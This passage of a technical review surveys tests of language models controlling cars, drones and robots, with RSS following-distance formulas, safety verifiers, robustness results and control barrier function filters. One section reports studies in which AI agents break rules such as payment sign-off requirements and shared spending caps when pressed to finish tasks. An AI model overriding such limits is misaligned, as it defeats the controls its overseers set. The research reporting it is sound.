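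Newer language models have been tested on other aviation tasks. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on cockpit emergencies, and *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in controller dialogues often sound right without making correct decisions. Neither measures whether a model can keep aircraft separated in flight, and there seems to be no published test of this with the strongest models of late 2026. Rerunning the 120 conflicts from 2024 would be an easy way to start, provided that the aircraft keep moving while the model generates its response.

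## Road vehicles, following distance and speed limits

A car needs more following distance the faster it drives, whereas a drone's minimum separation can be one fixed distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives a way to calculate the distance a car needs. Under the paper's model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a car must stay far enough back that it could still stop in time if the car ahead suddenly braked hard.

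### The safe following distance

The smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the car ahead, is

v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

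For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap must be about 58 m at a response time of 0.5 seconds and 120 m at 2 seconds. Even an instant response would require 39 m, because the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car.

A gap can become too short without any error by the rear car, for example when another car cuts in. RSS then requires the rear car to start braking within the response time and to continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) likewise describes RSS as rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem.

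The guarantee depends on the value chosen for b_max. If the front car could stop instantly, the required gap at a 0.5-second response time would rise from 58 m to 97 m. Very cautious values would disrupt normal traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the value.

The response time in the formula can be that of a separate braking program instead of the language model's. If the model takes 2 seconds but the program reacts in 0.5 seconds and can override it, 58 m is enough. The program can also calculate the highest safe acceleration with respect to each nearby car and apply the lowest of these values.

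### One model-driven car in scripted traffic

DiLu, an early system from 2023, used a language model to drive one car and gave the model a memory of past situations. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes how AgentsCoDriver and KoMA extended the approach to several cars. These systems now serve mainly as baselines.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) provides the most useful comparison for a stated following distance. GPT-4o drove one car in highway-env, a simple highway simulator, and its prompt included rules on following distance, unnecessary braking and the speed limit. The model ranked three manoeuvres, and a verifier picked the highest-ranked one it could confirm as safe. If none passed, the car braked hard.

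The team tested two ways of predicting the other cars. One assumed they would keep their current speed, while the other covered everything they could do within set physical and legal limits. With each method, the verifier either checked only for collisions or also enforced the traffic rules. The tests covered three traffic settings with ten starting situations each, and the team ran every situation three times.

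| Controller | Runs with a collision, out of 90 | Average steps that met the following-distance rule, out of 30 | Steps with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu, without the verifier | 23 | 12–16 | – |
| GPT-4o, steady speeds assumed, collision check only | 18 | 17–23 | 7% |
| GPT-4o, steady speeds assumed, rules enforced | 1 | 27–29 | 25–26% |
| GPT-4o, all allowed behaviour covered, collision check only | 0 | 20–25 | 4–8% |
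| GPT-4o, all allowed behaviour covered, rules enforced | 0 | 28 | 26–27% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of the prompt, because no run ended early in a crash. With the following-distance rule only in the prompt, the car met it in 65–83% of steps, depending on the setting. When the verifier also enforced the rule, this rose to 92–95%, but the car covered 16–25% less distance. Many runs started with the car already too close to the one ahead, so some early violations were unavoidable.

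Every run stayed within the speed limit, even DiLu's. This fits the earlier point that a speed limit on one vehicle is easier to keep than a minimum distance between two, although the simulator's fixed list of manoeuvres may also have helped.

Ninety runs without a collision are modest statistical evidence, because they cover only 30 different starting situations and lasted six simulated seconds each. If the three repeats of each situation always ended the same way, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%. The verifier's proof is a better reason for confidence, and it holds as long as the other cars stay within the predicted range of behaviour. The simulation also paused while GPT-4o replied. The car made a new decision every 0.2 simulated seconds, but GPT-4o averaged 5.56 seconds per reply in a separate test.

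Lin and colleagues also tested single decisions in 800 recorded urban traffic situations. Adding the rules to GPT-4o's prompt made its first suggestion only slightly more likely to be safe. Fine-tuning on recorded highway driving helped more. The first suggestions of the fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3 models passed the verifier more than 99% of the time, but this was not a closed-loop test.

Rules can also conflict. In one example, GPT-4o was instructed to "drive faster" as its car approached an intersection at 7.7 m/s. Its first two suggestions would have led to a collision. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, would have avoided one, but the car was going too fast to keep the required following distance without braking abruptly, which another rule restricted. The program therefore stopped the car.

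### A time-to-collision rule is not a following distance

Smaller models did worse without a verifier. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B drive one car in highway-env for 100 runs per road type. They prompted the models to treat a time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous and to speed up only when it was above 3 seconds in the current lane. For comparison, they trained a conventional neural network by trial and error.

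| Road | Qwen3-14B, runs with a collision | Gemma3-12B, runs with a collision | Conventional network, runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 13% | 9% | 11% |
| Simplified highway | 28% | 6% | 21% |
| Merge | 69% | 25% | 27% |

Gemma3-12B did best partly because it drove slowly. On the highway it averaged about 21 m/s, although the prompt asked for about 30 m/s when safe, and it never changed lanes. Driving this way helped less at the merge.

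These results do not show whether the models can keep a following distance, because the prompt gave them no distances, only the car's speed and the time to collision in each lane (the gap divided by the closing speed). Two cars both driving at 25 m/s are not closing, so the time to collision is infinite even when they are 5 m apart. The prompt would then allow the rear car to accelerate, whereas the RSS example would require a gap of 58 m. Anvar and colleagues do not report headway or speed-limit violations.

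The models also did not always follow the rule in their prompt. In one test case, the time to collision was 1 second in the left and centre lanes and 4 seconds in the right lane. The rule was to prefer the safer lane in such a case, but both models slowed down instead, though that might have been reasonable driving.

Average gaps can be misleading too. In a simplified merging task, *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same average gaps as human drivers but collided frequently. OpenAI's o3 had no collisions and left larger gaps. A study that reports only the average gap cannot show whether a model kept a minimum distance, because that depends on the smallest gap.

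Some designs use a second language model as the safety check. In *SARAD* (2026), the prompt makes avoiding collisions the driving model's main task. A separately trained model with 0.6 billion parameters estimates the chance that each proposed manoeuvre will cause a collision, and fixed rules take over if the estimate is too high. This check can catch some errors, but it is itself a learned estimate and, unlike Lin and colleagues' verifier, is not backed by a proof.

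### Several model-driven cars

When several cars use language models, each has to deal with the others' mistakes as well as its own. *ConvoyLLM* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a convoy of eight cars controlled by LLaMA-3.3 in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The models chose lanes and speed changes, and a conventional planner turned these choices into motion. The convoy drove 1,000 m on a three-lane highway 50 times at each of three traffic levels. All eight cars finished without a collision in 76% of runs with 20 other vehicles, 72% with 30 and 64% with 40.

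The planner aimed for a 10 m gap between convoy cars in the same lane, but only as a soft constraint. It added up weighted adjustments for as many as six neighbouring cars, so the adjustment for one car could outweigh the one needed to keep the gap to another. The target was also very short for a convoy travelling at about 25 m/s. It would leave 0.4 seconds to respond, assuming all cars could brake equally hard and the rear car did not accelerate first. Convoy cars might coordinate their braking that closely, but they cannot count on other traffic to do so. Lu and colleagues do not report how often gaps fell below 10 m or cars exceeded the speed limit in these runs. They also do not compare the system with the planner alone, so the collisions cannot be confidently attributed to the language model.

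Communication between the cars can help, but not reliably. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested cars driven by GPT-4o-mini in six accident-prone situations in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. Every half second of simulated time, each model chose a manoeuvre and could send a message to the other cars. After a failure caused by poor cooperation, the models discussed what had gone wrong and wrote a strategy, which the software added to later prompts. The table shows what share of the cars with a driving task collided, based on three rounds of training with 30 test runs each.

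| Situation | Untrained, no messages | Untrained, with messages | After the discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking with a blocked view | 93% | 91% | 1% |
| Red light | 93% | 60% | 0% |
| Left turn | 93% | 86% | 7% |
| Overtaking by negotiation | 90% | 88% | 3% |
| Highway merge | 100% | 67% | 7% |
| Highway exit | 33% | 53% | 18% |

At the highway exit, untrained models had more collisions when they used messages than when they did not, though the results varied considerably between training rounds. Some messages made sense to people, but the receiving model did not respond with a suitable manoeuvre. The trained models settled on short messages such as "hold" and "go".

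Cui and colleagues also trained DistilGPT2, a much smaller model, to copy the successful runs. Its collision rates ranged from 0% to 10%. In the overtaking task with a blocked view, it had no collisions, but 17% of the cars did not finish in time. The results show that in-context learning and training can prevent crashes in familiar situations. They do not include minimum gaps or speed-limit violations, so they do not show whether the cars kept a safe following distance.

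The more recent *CoLMIN* (2026) has the same gap. It also has cars negotiate, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and reports driving scores of 66.0 and 67.2, compared with about 59 for an earlier system.

### Removing the safety layer

In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) weakened the safety layer while keeping the same model and prompt. They simulated 22 cars on a 230 m circular track, all controlled by GLM-4-Flash, which chose a speed change every half second. They instructed the model, in Chinese, never to hit the car ahead and to aim for about 30 km/h, but did not give it a minimum distance.

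With the full safety layer, there were no collisions in the 300-second test. A weaker version allowed 84, and a minimal version 7,848. The study does not define how it counted collisions. If it counted every car in contact at every 0.1-second step, 7,848 would be about 12% of the 66,000 possible cases, and one long overlap could account for many of the collisions. Each version was also run only once. Still, the difference is large enough to show that prompting this model to avoid collisions was not enough on its own to prevent them.

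The task was also difficult because a model that followed the target speed closely could not keep the RSS distance, and this conflict was not mentioned in the prompt. When the cars were evenly spaced, the gaps were about 6 m. With the acceleration and braking values from the RSS example and a response time of 0.5 seconds, a 6 m gap is safe only up to about 19 km/h. At the prompt's target speed of 30 km/h, the gap would have to be 11 m.

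The model was also inconsistent. At one point, three cars were travelling at nearly the same speed with gaps between 5.0 and 5.5 m. Two slowed slightly, while the one with the shortest gap sped up. Qi and Guan found that in 18% of decision rounds, at least one pair of cars in similar situations made opposite speed changes. Lowering the temperature from 0.6 to 0.1 reduced the variation in speed by only about 7%, so random token selection does not seem to be the main cause.

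The full safety layer prevented contact in this run, but gaps between cars still dropped below 2.5 m, which Qi and Guan count as dangerous. The layer did not enforce a distance that large. It braked hard when a collision was less than 2 seconds away and, as a last resort, cut a car's speed to 0.5 m/s when the gap fell below 0.2 m.

In CoMAL, an earlier design that Qi and Guan describe, the language model adjusts the settings of a conventional car-following formula, including its minimum gap. The formula then controls the acceleration, which smooths out sudden changes in the model's decisions. But a model that can set the minimum gap to any value can also weaken the limit, as with the safety weight in Yan and colleagues' July 2026 design.

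### What road records can show

A company could apply RSS to a car driven by a language model, because the rules do not depend on how the car chooses its actions. A company's paper about a driving model may not show whether the company's vehicles have a safety check. For example, Lin and colleagues' overview lists EMMA, a Waymo research model that describes traffic and plans a path, as having no safety check, but Waymo's robotaxis may still have one.

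Records from public roads reflect the whole system, including the sensors, the driving model, any safety layer and sometimes a human safety driver. They can show how often the vehicle crashes, but measuring the rate of rare events takes a great deal of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system does no worse would take three million hours, or 90 million miles, without a fatal accident.

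Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a rate a thousand times lower, which they estimate would take 30 billion miles to test. They add that any change to the planning software would require starting the test again. The same would apply to a new language model or an edited prompt, unless other evidence showed the change was harmless. The type of driving also matters, because a car can cover many miles on empty roads without having to keep its distance.

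Following distance is easier to measure than fatal accidents. If a car records its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap, software can calculate the RSS distance at every moment and count violations. These counts could show within hours that a vehicle often follows too closely, but not whether the model or the safety layer was responsible for the safe gaps.

Suppose one model proposes an unsafe manoeuvre once an hour and its safety layer misses one in 10,000. Another proposes 100 an hour, but its safety layer misses one in a million. Both vehicles would carry out an average of one unsafe manoeuvre every 10,000 hours, although the second model is 100 times worse. To tell the models apart, the company would have to record every proposal, including those the safety layer blocked.

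Counting human interventions only partly solves this problem, because a safety driver sees what the car does and not what the model proposed. Counting automatic overrides is more informative, but the number depends on how cautious the safety layer is. In Lin and colleagues' tests, with the same model and prompt, enforcing the traffic rules raised the share of steps with emergency braking from 4–8% to about 26%.

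In simulation, researchers can remove the safety layer without endangering anyone, as Qi and Guan did. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that is accurate for one driving system may not be for another, because people may react differently to unfamiliar driving. A language model that brakes unexpectedly could confuse the human driver behind it in a way that scripted cars do not reproduce.

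## Tests with denser traffic, unfamiliar partners, noisy inputs and competing goals

Distribution shift, the difference between the conditions in training and in use, also affects a model that learns from examples in its prompt. A drone's prompt might contain examples from light traffic, with distances in metres, accurate positions and neighbours that give way. Even with the same model and instructions, there would be a shift if traffic became heavier, distances were given in feet, the position sensor drifted or a neighbour did not give way.

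A controller's failure rate can rise just because familiar situations occur in a different mix. Suppose a controller fails in 0.1% of uncrowded situations and 10% of crowded ones. If 1% of the test situations are crowded, it fails in about 0.2% of all test situations. In traffic where 30% of situations are crowded, it fails in about 3%.

### Denser traffic

Denser traffic leaves any controller less room for error. It can also make the examples in a prompt misleading, for instance by encouraging lane changes into gaps that are now too short. In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supplying past experience to GPT-6 Astra as it drove one car in highway-env. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions without a collision.

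| Source of past experience | Successful runs, five lanes, density 2.5 | Successful runs, five lanes, density 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 73% | 47% |
| KoMA | 67% | 60% |
| RESPOND | 83% | 77% |
| XMind | 90% | 83% |

Only DiLu's drop is clearly too large to be due to chance. The drops also combine the effects of denser traffic and unfamiliar examples. To isolate the effect of the examples, Guo and colleagues kept the traffic dense and changed only the source of XMind's stored cases. XMind succeeded in 90% of runs with cases from matching scenarios and 83% with cases from other scenarios, a difference that could also be due to chance.

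In dense traffic, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50% of runs when given only a description of the current moment, and in 67% when also given the two previous observations. These rates are based on collisions, not breaches of a minimum distance, so they don't measure how closely the car passed others in successful runs.

Denser traffic can hurt a conventional network more than a language model. *RESPOND* (2025) compared DiLu with a network trained for 600,000 driving episodes. DiLu's success rate fell from 70% in four-lane traffic to 35% in dense five-lane traffic, while the network's fell from 69% to 10%. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, drones also collided more often when there were more than 30 of them, whichever controller flew them.

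### Similar past cases and unfamiliar partners

DiLu and many systems like it add to the prompt the stored situations that most resemble the current traffic. To find them, the software turns the description of the current traffic into a list of numbers and picks the stored cases whose lists are closest, even if none of those cases is much like the current situation.

Two descriptions can also be similar overall but differ in the one number that matters. A car 12 m ahead that is 2 m/s slower leaves six seconds before a collision, but one that is 12 m/s slower leaves one second. An example from the first situation could lead the model to hold its speed in the second. Retrieval therefore tends to be least useful in new situations, where the model most needs help, because no stored case has the right answer but the prompt still includes one as a guide.

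Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, tested whether retrieving stored cases helped GPT-4o-mini drive through a simulated highway merge. Without stored cases, the car avoided a collision in 51 of 100 runs. They built ten collections of cases, each from eight practice runs, and retrieved cases using a version of DiLu's method. The car avoided a collision in 67% of runs with the best collection, but in only 11% to 37% with the other nine. On average, retrieval lowered the share of collision-free runs by 20 percentage points.

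The gain from the best collection may not have come from its content, since about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text raised the rate to 80%, apparently by making the model brake earlier. A single sentence telling the model to drive defensively and prefer SLOWER when uncertain raised it to 98%. With that instruction, the model chose SLOWER in 99.9% of its decisions, so it was no more useful than a program that always chose SLOWER, which also scored 98%.

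Unfamiliar partners are a problem because the right action depends on what the other vehicle will do next, which its current position and speed may not reveal. In another of Jia and Li's tests, the car followed one that repeatedly drove off and braked hard. Retrieval raised the share of runs without a collision from 45% to 95%. But the share with retrieval fell to 5% when the car ahead switched between driving and braking more quickly, and to 0% when it started farther ahead. These changes may have made the task itself harder. Even with the original car, though, the share with retrieval was only 10% when the model had a different set of practice runs, so success depended heavily on which examples it had.

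Each of these figures comes from only 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by late-2026 standards. Llama-3.3-70B had no collisions in any of its 20 stop-and-go runs, without any stored cases.

A harder test required the model to learn which type of car it was following. The car ahead either drove harmlessly or tapped its brakes twice and then braked hard. The model succeeded if it avoided a collision without driving too slowly overall. A program that was told the car's type passed every run, but no version of the GPT-4o-mini system succeeded in any of the 20 runs behind a car that braked hard. When the prompt included the observations of both brake taps, the model avoided every collision, but only by driving too slowly. It also drove too slowly behind many of the harmless cars.

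The equivalent for drones would be meeting another operator's fleet that follows different rules for giving way. Sharifi and colleagues' GRPO-trained model already had trouble with rule-based drones in mixed traffic.

Guo and colleagues reduce the risk of misleading examples in two ways. They simulate several possible actions for each stored case, with small changes in the traffic, and keep the case only if some actions prove safe and others dangerous. The model also first decides without the example, and reconsiders only if the closest matching case has a different recommended action. Even so, on 138 recorded moments from the most extreme real events, the examples slightly increased the estimated risk, though this is weak evidence because the increase came from only three changed decisions. On two larger sets of ordinary high-risk events, the examples reduced the estimated risk by about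 two percentage points.

*Large Language Models for Control* (2025) reports that controllers that looked up past episodes often performed well, but did worse than the others when a new instruction removed or discouraged one of the available controls. The examples they retrieved still came from episodes in which that control was allowed.

### Different wording, number formats and sensor readings

A change in format can affect a model even when the meaning stays the same. For example, software may split 1549 and 1,549 into different tokens. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that number formatting alone significantly reduced accuracy in arithmetic, and that explaining the format in the prompt barely helped. Multiplication was much harder than addition or subtraction, which matters for separation because calculating a straight-line distance from coordinates involves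 squaring differences. Ordinary code can avoid the problem by calculating the distances and always writing them in the same format. This should preferably be the format used in training, because Sharifi and colleagues' retrained model was also sensitive to prompt format.

The best evidence on current models comes from robot arms. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models follow instructions in a simulator, such as picking up a block of a certain colour, and then changed one condition at a time. Scores are out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

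| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 96 | 97 | 86 |
| Reworded instruction | 86 | 85 | 79 | 77 |
| Different background and lighting | 84 | 80 | 81 | 78 |
| Different camera position | 85 | 86 | 77 | 72 |
| Different starting pose | 79 | 83 | 84 | 80 |
| Degraded images | 68 | 18 | 76 | 60 |

Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowered every model's score by 9 to 18 points. Degraded images, with missing frames, covered lenses or noise, reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 96 to 18. Sol did better than Claude Opus 5.5 with reworded instructions, but Opus did best of all the models with degraded images. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) also found that robot models rank differently on changes in language and changes in vision, so a model that does well on one still needs to be tested on the other.

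Smaller specialised models have similar problems. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the robot model π0.5 did worse with paraphrased, vague or overly detailed instructions. When told only to "put the apple away", it at first moved its arm around without aiming for the apple.

These tests measured whether robots completed tasks, not whether they kept a safe distance. A robot arm can also pause while the model thinks, and in a smaller set of tests GPT-6 Astra took about half an hour per task on average. The scores show that even strong models are sensitive to such changes, but they cannot be used to calculate how often a model would breach minimum separation.

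*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that explains its decision and plans 64 points along the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds. The test added noise, fog, darkness or glare to camera images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes. With clean images, the planned points were on average 2.00 m from the car's actual path. The disturbances increased this only to between 2.01 and 2.30 m.

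Individual plans changed much more than this average shows, because some moved closer to the real path while others moved away. The share of plans that differed from the clean version by more than 5 m ranged from 18% in light fog to 71% with the heaviest noise. This measure appears to combine the differences at all 64 points, so 5 m means a typical shift of about 0.6 m per point. When the model's explanation stayed the same, the combined difference averaged 4.1 m, or about 0.5 m per point. When the explanation changed, it averaged 21.8 m, or about 2.7 m per point, which is most of a lane's width.

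Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest treating a change in explanation as a warning sign. But a car in real fog has no clean image to compare with, so a monitor would need another reference, such as the explanation from a moment earlier. The study also used recorded scenes, so the plans never affected what the car faced next.

A model that receives positions instead of images needs to leave a margin for errors in those positions. Suppose two drones must stay 5 m apart, and each drone's position along the line between them has a typical error of 1 m, independent of the other's. The measured gap then has a typical error of about 1.4 m. To allow for three times that error, the drones need a measured gap of about 9.2 m. If the prompt gives only the 5 m limit, the model has to work out this margin itself.

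### Errors in the model's own history

A controller's prompt often includes its own earlier replies. Because a language model continues text plausibly, a series of bad replies can make another one more likely. The model's own mistakes then cause a distribution shift, because the examples in the prompt contain no such series.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* reports a test of how language models handle radio conversations with a pilot. Ghazanfari and colleagues transcribed the 36 exchanges between a pilot and air traffic controllers on a flight around San Francisco Bay, then had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the controller. They wrote five prompts, ranging from a simple description of the role to a long list of rules, prohibitions and examples. The models produced 540 conversations in total.

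The team scored each reply from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the real controller's words and their order. When the prompt also included a full conversation from another flight, replies scored 0.244 under the simplest prompt and 0.159 under the strictest. Under the strictest prompt, the models often answered just "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. That reply then became part of the conversation history, and the models gave more replies like it.

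The team then replaced the models' earlier replies with what the real controllers had said. With the strictest prompt, all nine models improved and the score rose to 0.224, but the change made no difference with the simplest prompt. Most of the strict prompt's disadvantage therefore came from errors accumulating across replies rather than from an inability to answer each call.

The study measured radio phraseology, not separation, and a reply can use the usual wording but give the wrong instruction. GPT-5.5, as judge, gave the models about 4.1 out of 5 for concise replies and correct use of call signs, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert scored them about a point higher but also rated correctness lowest. Giving the models the true history did not improve the judge's overall rating, and it led them to invent more details, such as wind readings.

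The same mechanism could affect a drone controller that reads its own past actions. After ten replies of "no change", an eleventh may become more likely even though the drone ahead has started to slow down. New position readings might break the pattern, whereas the pilot's messages in the radio conversation were fixed and never included a correction of a bad reply. But nobody can insert the correct history during a flight, because that would require knowing the right actions.

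Deleting the history altogether can also hurt performance. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a box in all four layouts with its history but in only two without it. Both times it failed, it kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt. A reasonable compromise would be to keep recent measured positions and speeds, which Guo and colleagues found helpful, and leave out the model's older explanations.

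Models that reason before answering may be less affected. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many steps and inserted errors into the models' earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made next, and this was true of larger models too. But models that reasoned first were largely unaffected.

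In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that including failed attempts in the prompt reduced performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and that outside feedback did not remove the effect. Their set-up resembles a safety program that rejects a manoeuvre and asks the model to try again. Li and Zhou's checker shows the model the rejected path, which could make the model more likely to propose a similar one, although the checker's final hold does not depend on the model's reply.

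### When keeping the limit costs the task

A model can understand a limit, have accurate information and still break the limit to complete its task. Ordinary tests may miss this if they always include a safe way to finish. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents become more likely to give up safety rules when they cannot complete a task while following them.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office tasks that could not be finished without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still needed a second signature. The only acceptable outcome was to do part of the work and report back. The study tested 12 open models, with and without a push to continue until the task was finished.

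The models broke the rule more often when it was in an internal document (32.2% of runs without the push and 43.6% with it) than when it was in the user's instructions (4.7% and 8.5%). In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with the push, the rule had appeared on screen before the model first used a work tool. Kruthof similarly found that models could restate constraints they were not following.

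With the push, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) also found large differences in simulated economic decisions. As performance targets rose over 30 periods, some agents began to break limits they had kept before, while others continued to comply. A few easy flights would therefore not show whether a drone's model would keep to its limits under pressure.

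Groups of agents can break a shared limit even if each agent follows its own. In *EAIR* (2026), each of several agents was allowed to approve payments of up to $20, but together they were allowed to spend no more than $40 a quarter. They exceeded the shared cap in 48 of 60 simulated quarters, and in 47 of those every payment was within the individual limit. They exceeded it 70% of the time under mild pressure and 87% under strong pressure, so poor coordination probably mattered more than the added pressure. A cap on a radio platform's total load is the same kind of shared limit, and so is the capacity of a lane that is safe for one drone but not two.

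These results may not carry over fully to vehicles. An office agent has many steps in which to get around a rule, whereas an LLM controller may have only five manoeuvres to choose from. Models may also break rules less often when the risk is a crash rather than a missing signature. But a drone told to deliver on time faces a similar conflict, and software that prompts the model for a new action after every hold could act like the push to continue.

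The few examples from driving are mixed. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's unsafe suggestions came after an instruction to "drive faster". The small models that Anvar and colleagues tested were told to keep their speed high but drove slowly, which was an easy way to avoid other cars in the simulator.

A simple, direct test for drones would have one drone hover in the middle of a passage 8 m wide, with a minimum separation of 5 m. Any drone that flew through would have to come within 4 m of it, so the only safe choice would be to wait or turn back. Researchers could add a deadline and count how often each model went through anyway. No one seems to have published such a test with a current model.

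### Where broad knowledge helps

Language models also have an advantage in unfamiliar situations, because their training covers far more than any set of driving or flying examples. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that driving systems based on language models coped better with corrupted sensor data than conventional systems and had fewer collisions. Systems that reasoned over several turns did less well, possibly because their errors accumulated.

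Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, use this broad knowledge to prepare for hazards that a robot has never met. Their system, FORTRESS, does the slow work before an emergency:

1. A model that processes images, Molmo, marks possible emergency landing sites, such as empty flat roofs.
2. A language model lists general dangers, such as fire, nearby people or construction work.
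3. Software compares descriptions of the surroundings with each danger. It sets a threshold for each, so that only a small share of known safe scenes would trigger a warning.
4. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, a conventional planner finds a path to a landing site that avoids the places marked as dangerous.

On a drone, the slow queries took about 4 to 16 seconds each. In an emergency, the danger check took 0.011 seconds and the planner 1.28 seconds. In simulation, the system found a safe path to a roof and followed it in more than 90% of cases. In the others, every roof had something unsafe on it, and the system found no acceptable plan.

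The system could also recognise dangerous combinations of individually safe things. A walking robot in a room under construction treated a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard. With the best text-comparison model tested there, it detected 82% of the unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, when asked about each scene directly, caught all the unsafe scenes but also flagged 30% of the safe ones and took almost 3 seconds per query. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms and answer faster.

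An 18% miss rate is too high for a hard limit, but the alternative may be a drone that does not recognise such hazards at all. FORTRESS is less suited to keeping moving drones apart. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers about 26 m while the planner runs, and Ganai and colleagues leave better handling of moving obstacles to future work. The models also do not set or enforce the separation distances. In the simulation, the team set these at 2 m from physical obstacles and 4 m from the other dangers, and the conventional planner had to keep them.

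## How safety filters and fallback controllers keep vehicles apart

Like the planner in FORTRESS, a safety filter keeps distances that a language model does not enforce. It checks each action that a controller proposes, then passes it on, changes it or blocks it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that these filters do not depend on the controller, so the same filter can work with a language model, a neural network or a person. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a robot laboratory that people use over the internet. A filter adjusts users' commands to keep the robots at least a minimum distance apart. In one experiment, ten small robots swapped positions with the filter running.

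### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, is non-negative exactly in the safe states. For two drones with minimum separation D, a simple choice is

h = ‖p_i − p_j‖² − D².

Keeping h from falling at all would be far too strict, because no two drones could ever approach each other. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain a weaker condition that is still sufficient. In its simplest form it is

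dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. The drones may use up the room between them, but more and more slowly as it runs out. If h starts at 800 and α is 1 per second, h is still at least 294 after one second and 5 after five seconds. It never reaches zero.

The condition translates into a cap on closing speed. When two drones are a distance d apart and close at speed c, d² falls at a rate of 2dc, so

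c ≤ α(d² − D²)/(2d).

With D = 10 m and α = 1 per second, the drones may close at up to 13.3 m/s when they are 30 m apart, up to 1.8 m/s when they are 12 m apart, and not at all at 10 m. A smaller α makes the filter more cautious, so at α = 0.2 per second the cap at 30 m is 2.7 m/s.

The filter then finds the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh for every pair.

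Suppose a neighbour hovers 30 m away, and the proposed velocity is 15 m/s towards it and 5 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the neighbour to 13.3 m/s and keeps the sideways speed the same. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Each pair of vehicles adds one linear inequality, so ordinary software can solve the problem quickly. With a single inequality and no limits on the action, a direct formula gives the solution.

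### Why limited braking needs a different function

The example assumes that a drone can change its velocity instantly. A real drone takes time to do so, and h = d² − D² does not include its current speed. Two drones of the weaker delivery type in Sharifi and colleagues' simulations each brake at 1.02 m/s². If they were 30 m apart and closing at the permitted 13.3 m/s, they would need 44 m to stop closing but would have only 20 m before breaching the minimum separation.

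If the filter controls acceleration, dh/dt depends only on the current positions and velocities. The filter's command does not appear in the condition, so no command can satisfy it once it fails.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, solve both problems by including speed in the function:

h = √(2(a_i + a_j)(d − D)) − c,

where a_i and a_j are the greatest accelerations of the two robots. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still brake in time. Only motion along the line between the robots counts, so the function does not restrict robots that are moving apart.

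The table compares the two caps for D = 10 m, using α = 1 per second for the simple cap and combined braking of 2.04 m/s² for the other.

| Distance | Simple cap on closing speed | Braking needed to stay under the simple cap | Cap that accounts for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 49.5 m/s | 25.0 m/s² | 19.2 m/s |
| 50 m | 24.0 m/s | 12.5 m/s² | 12.8 m/s |
| 30 m | 13.3 m/s | 7.4 m/s² | 9.0 m/s |
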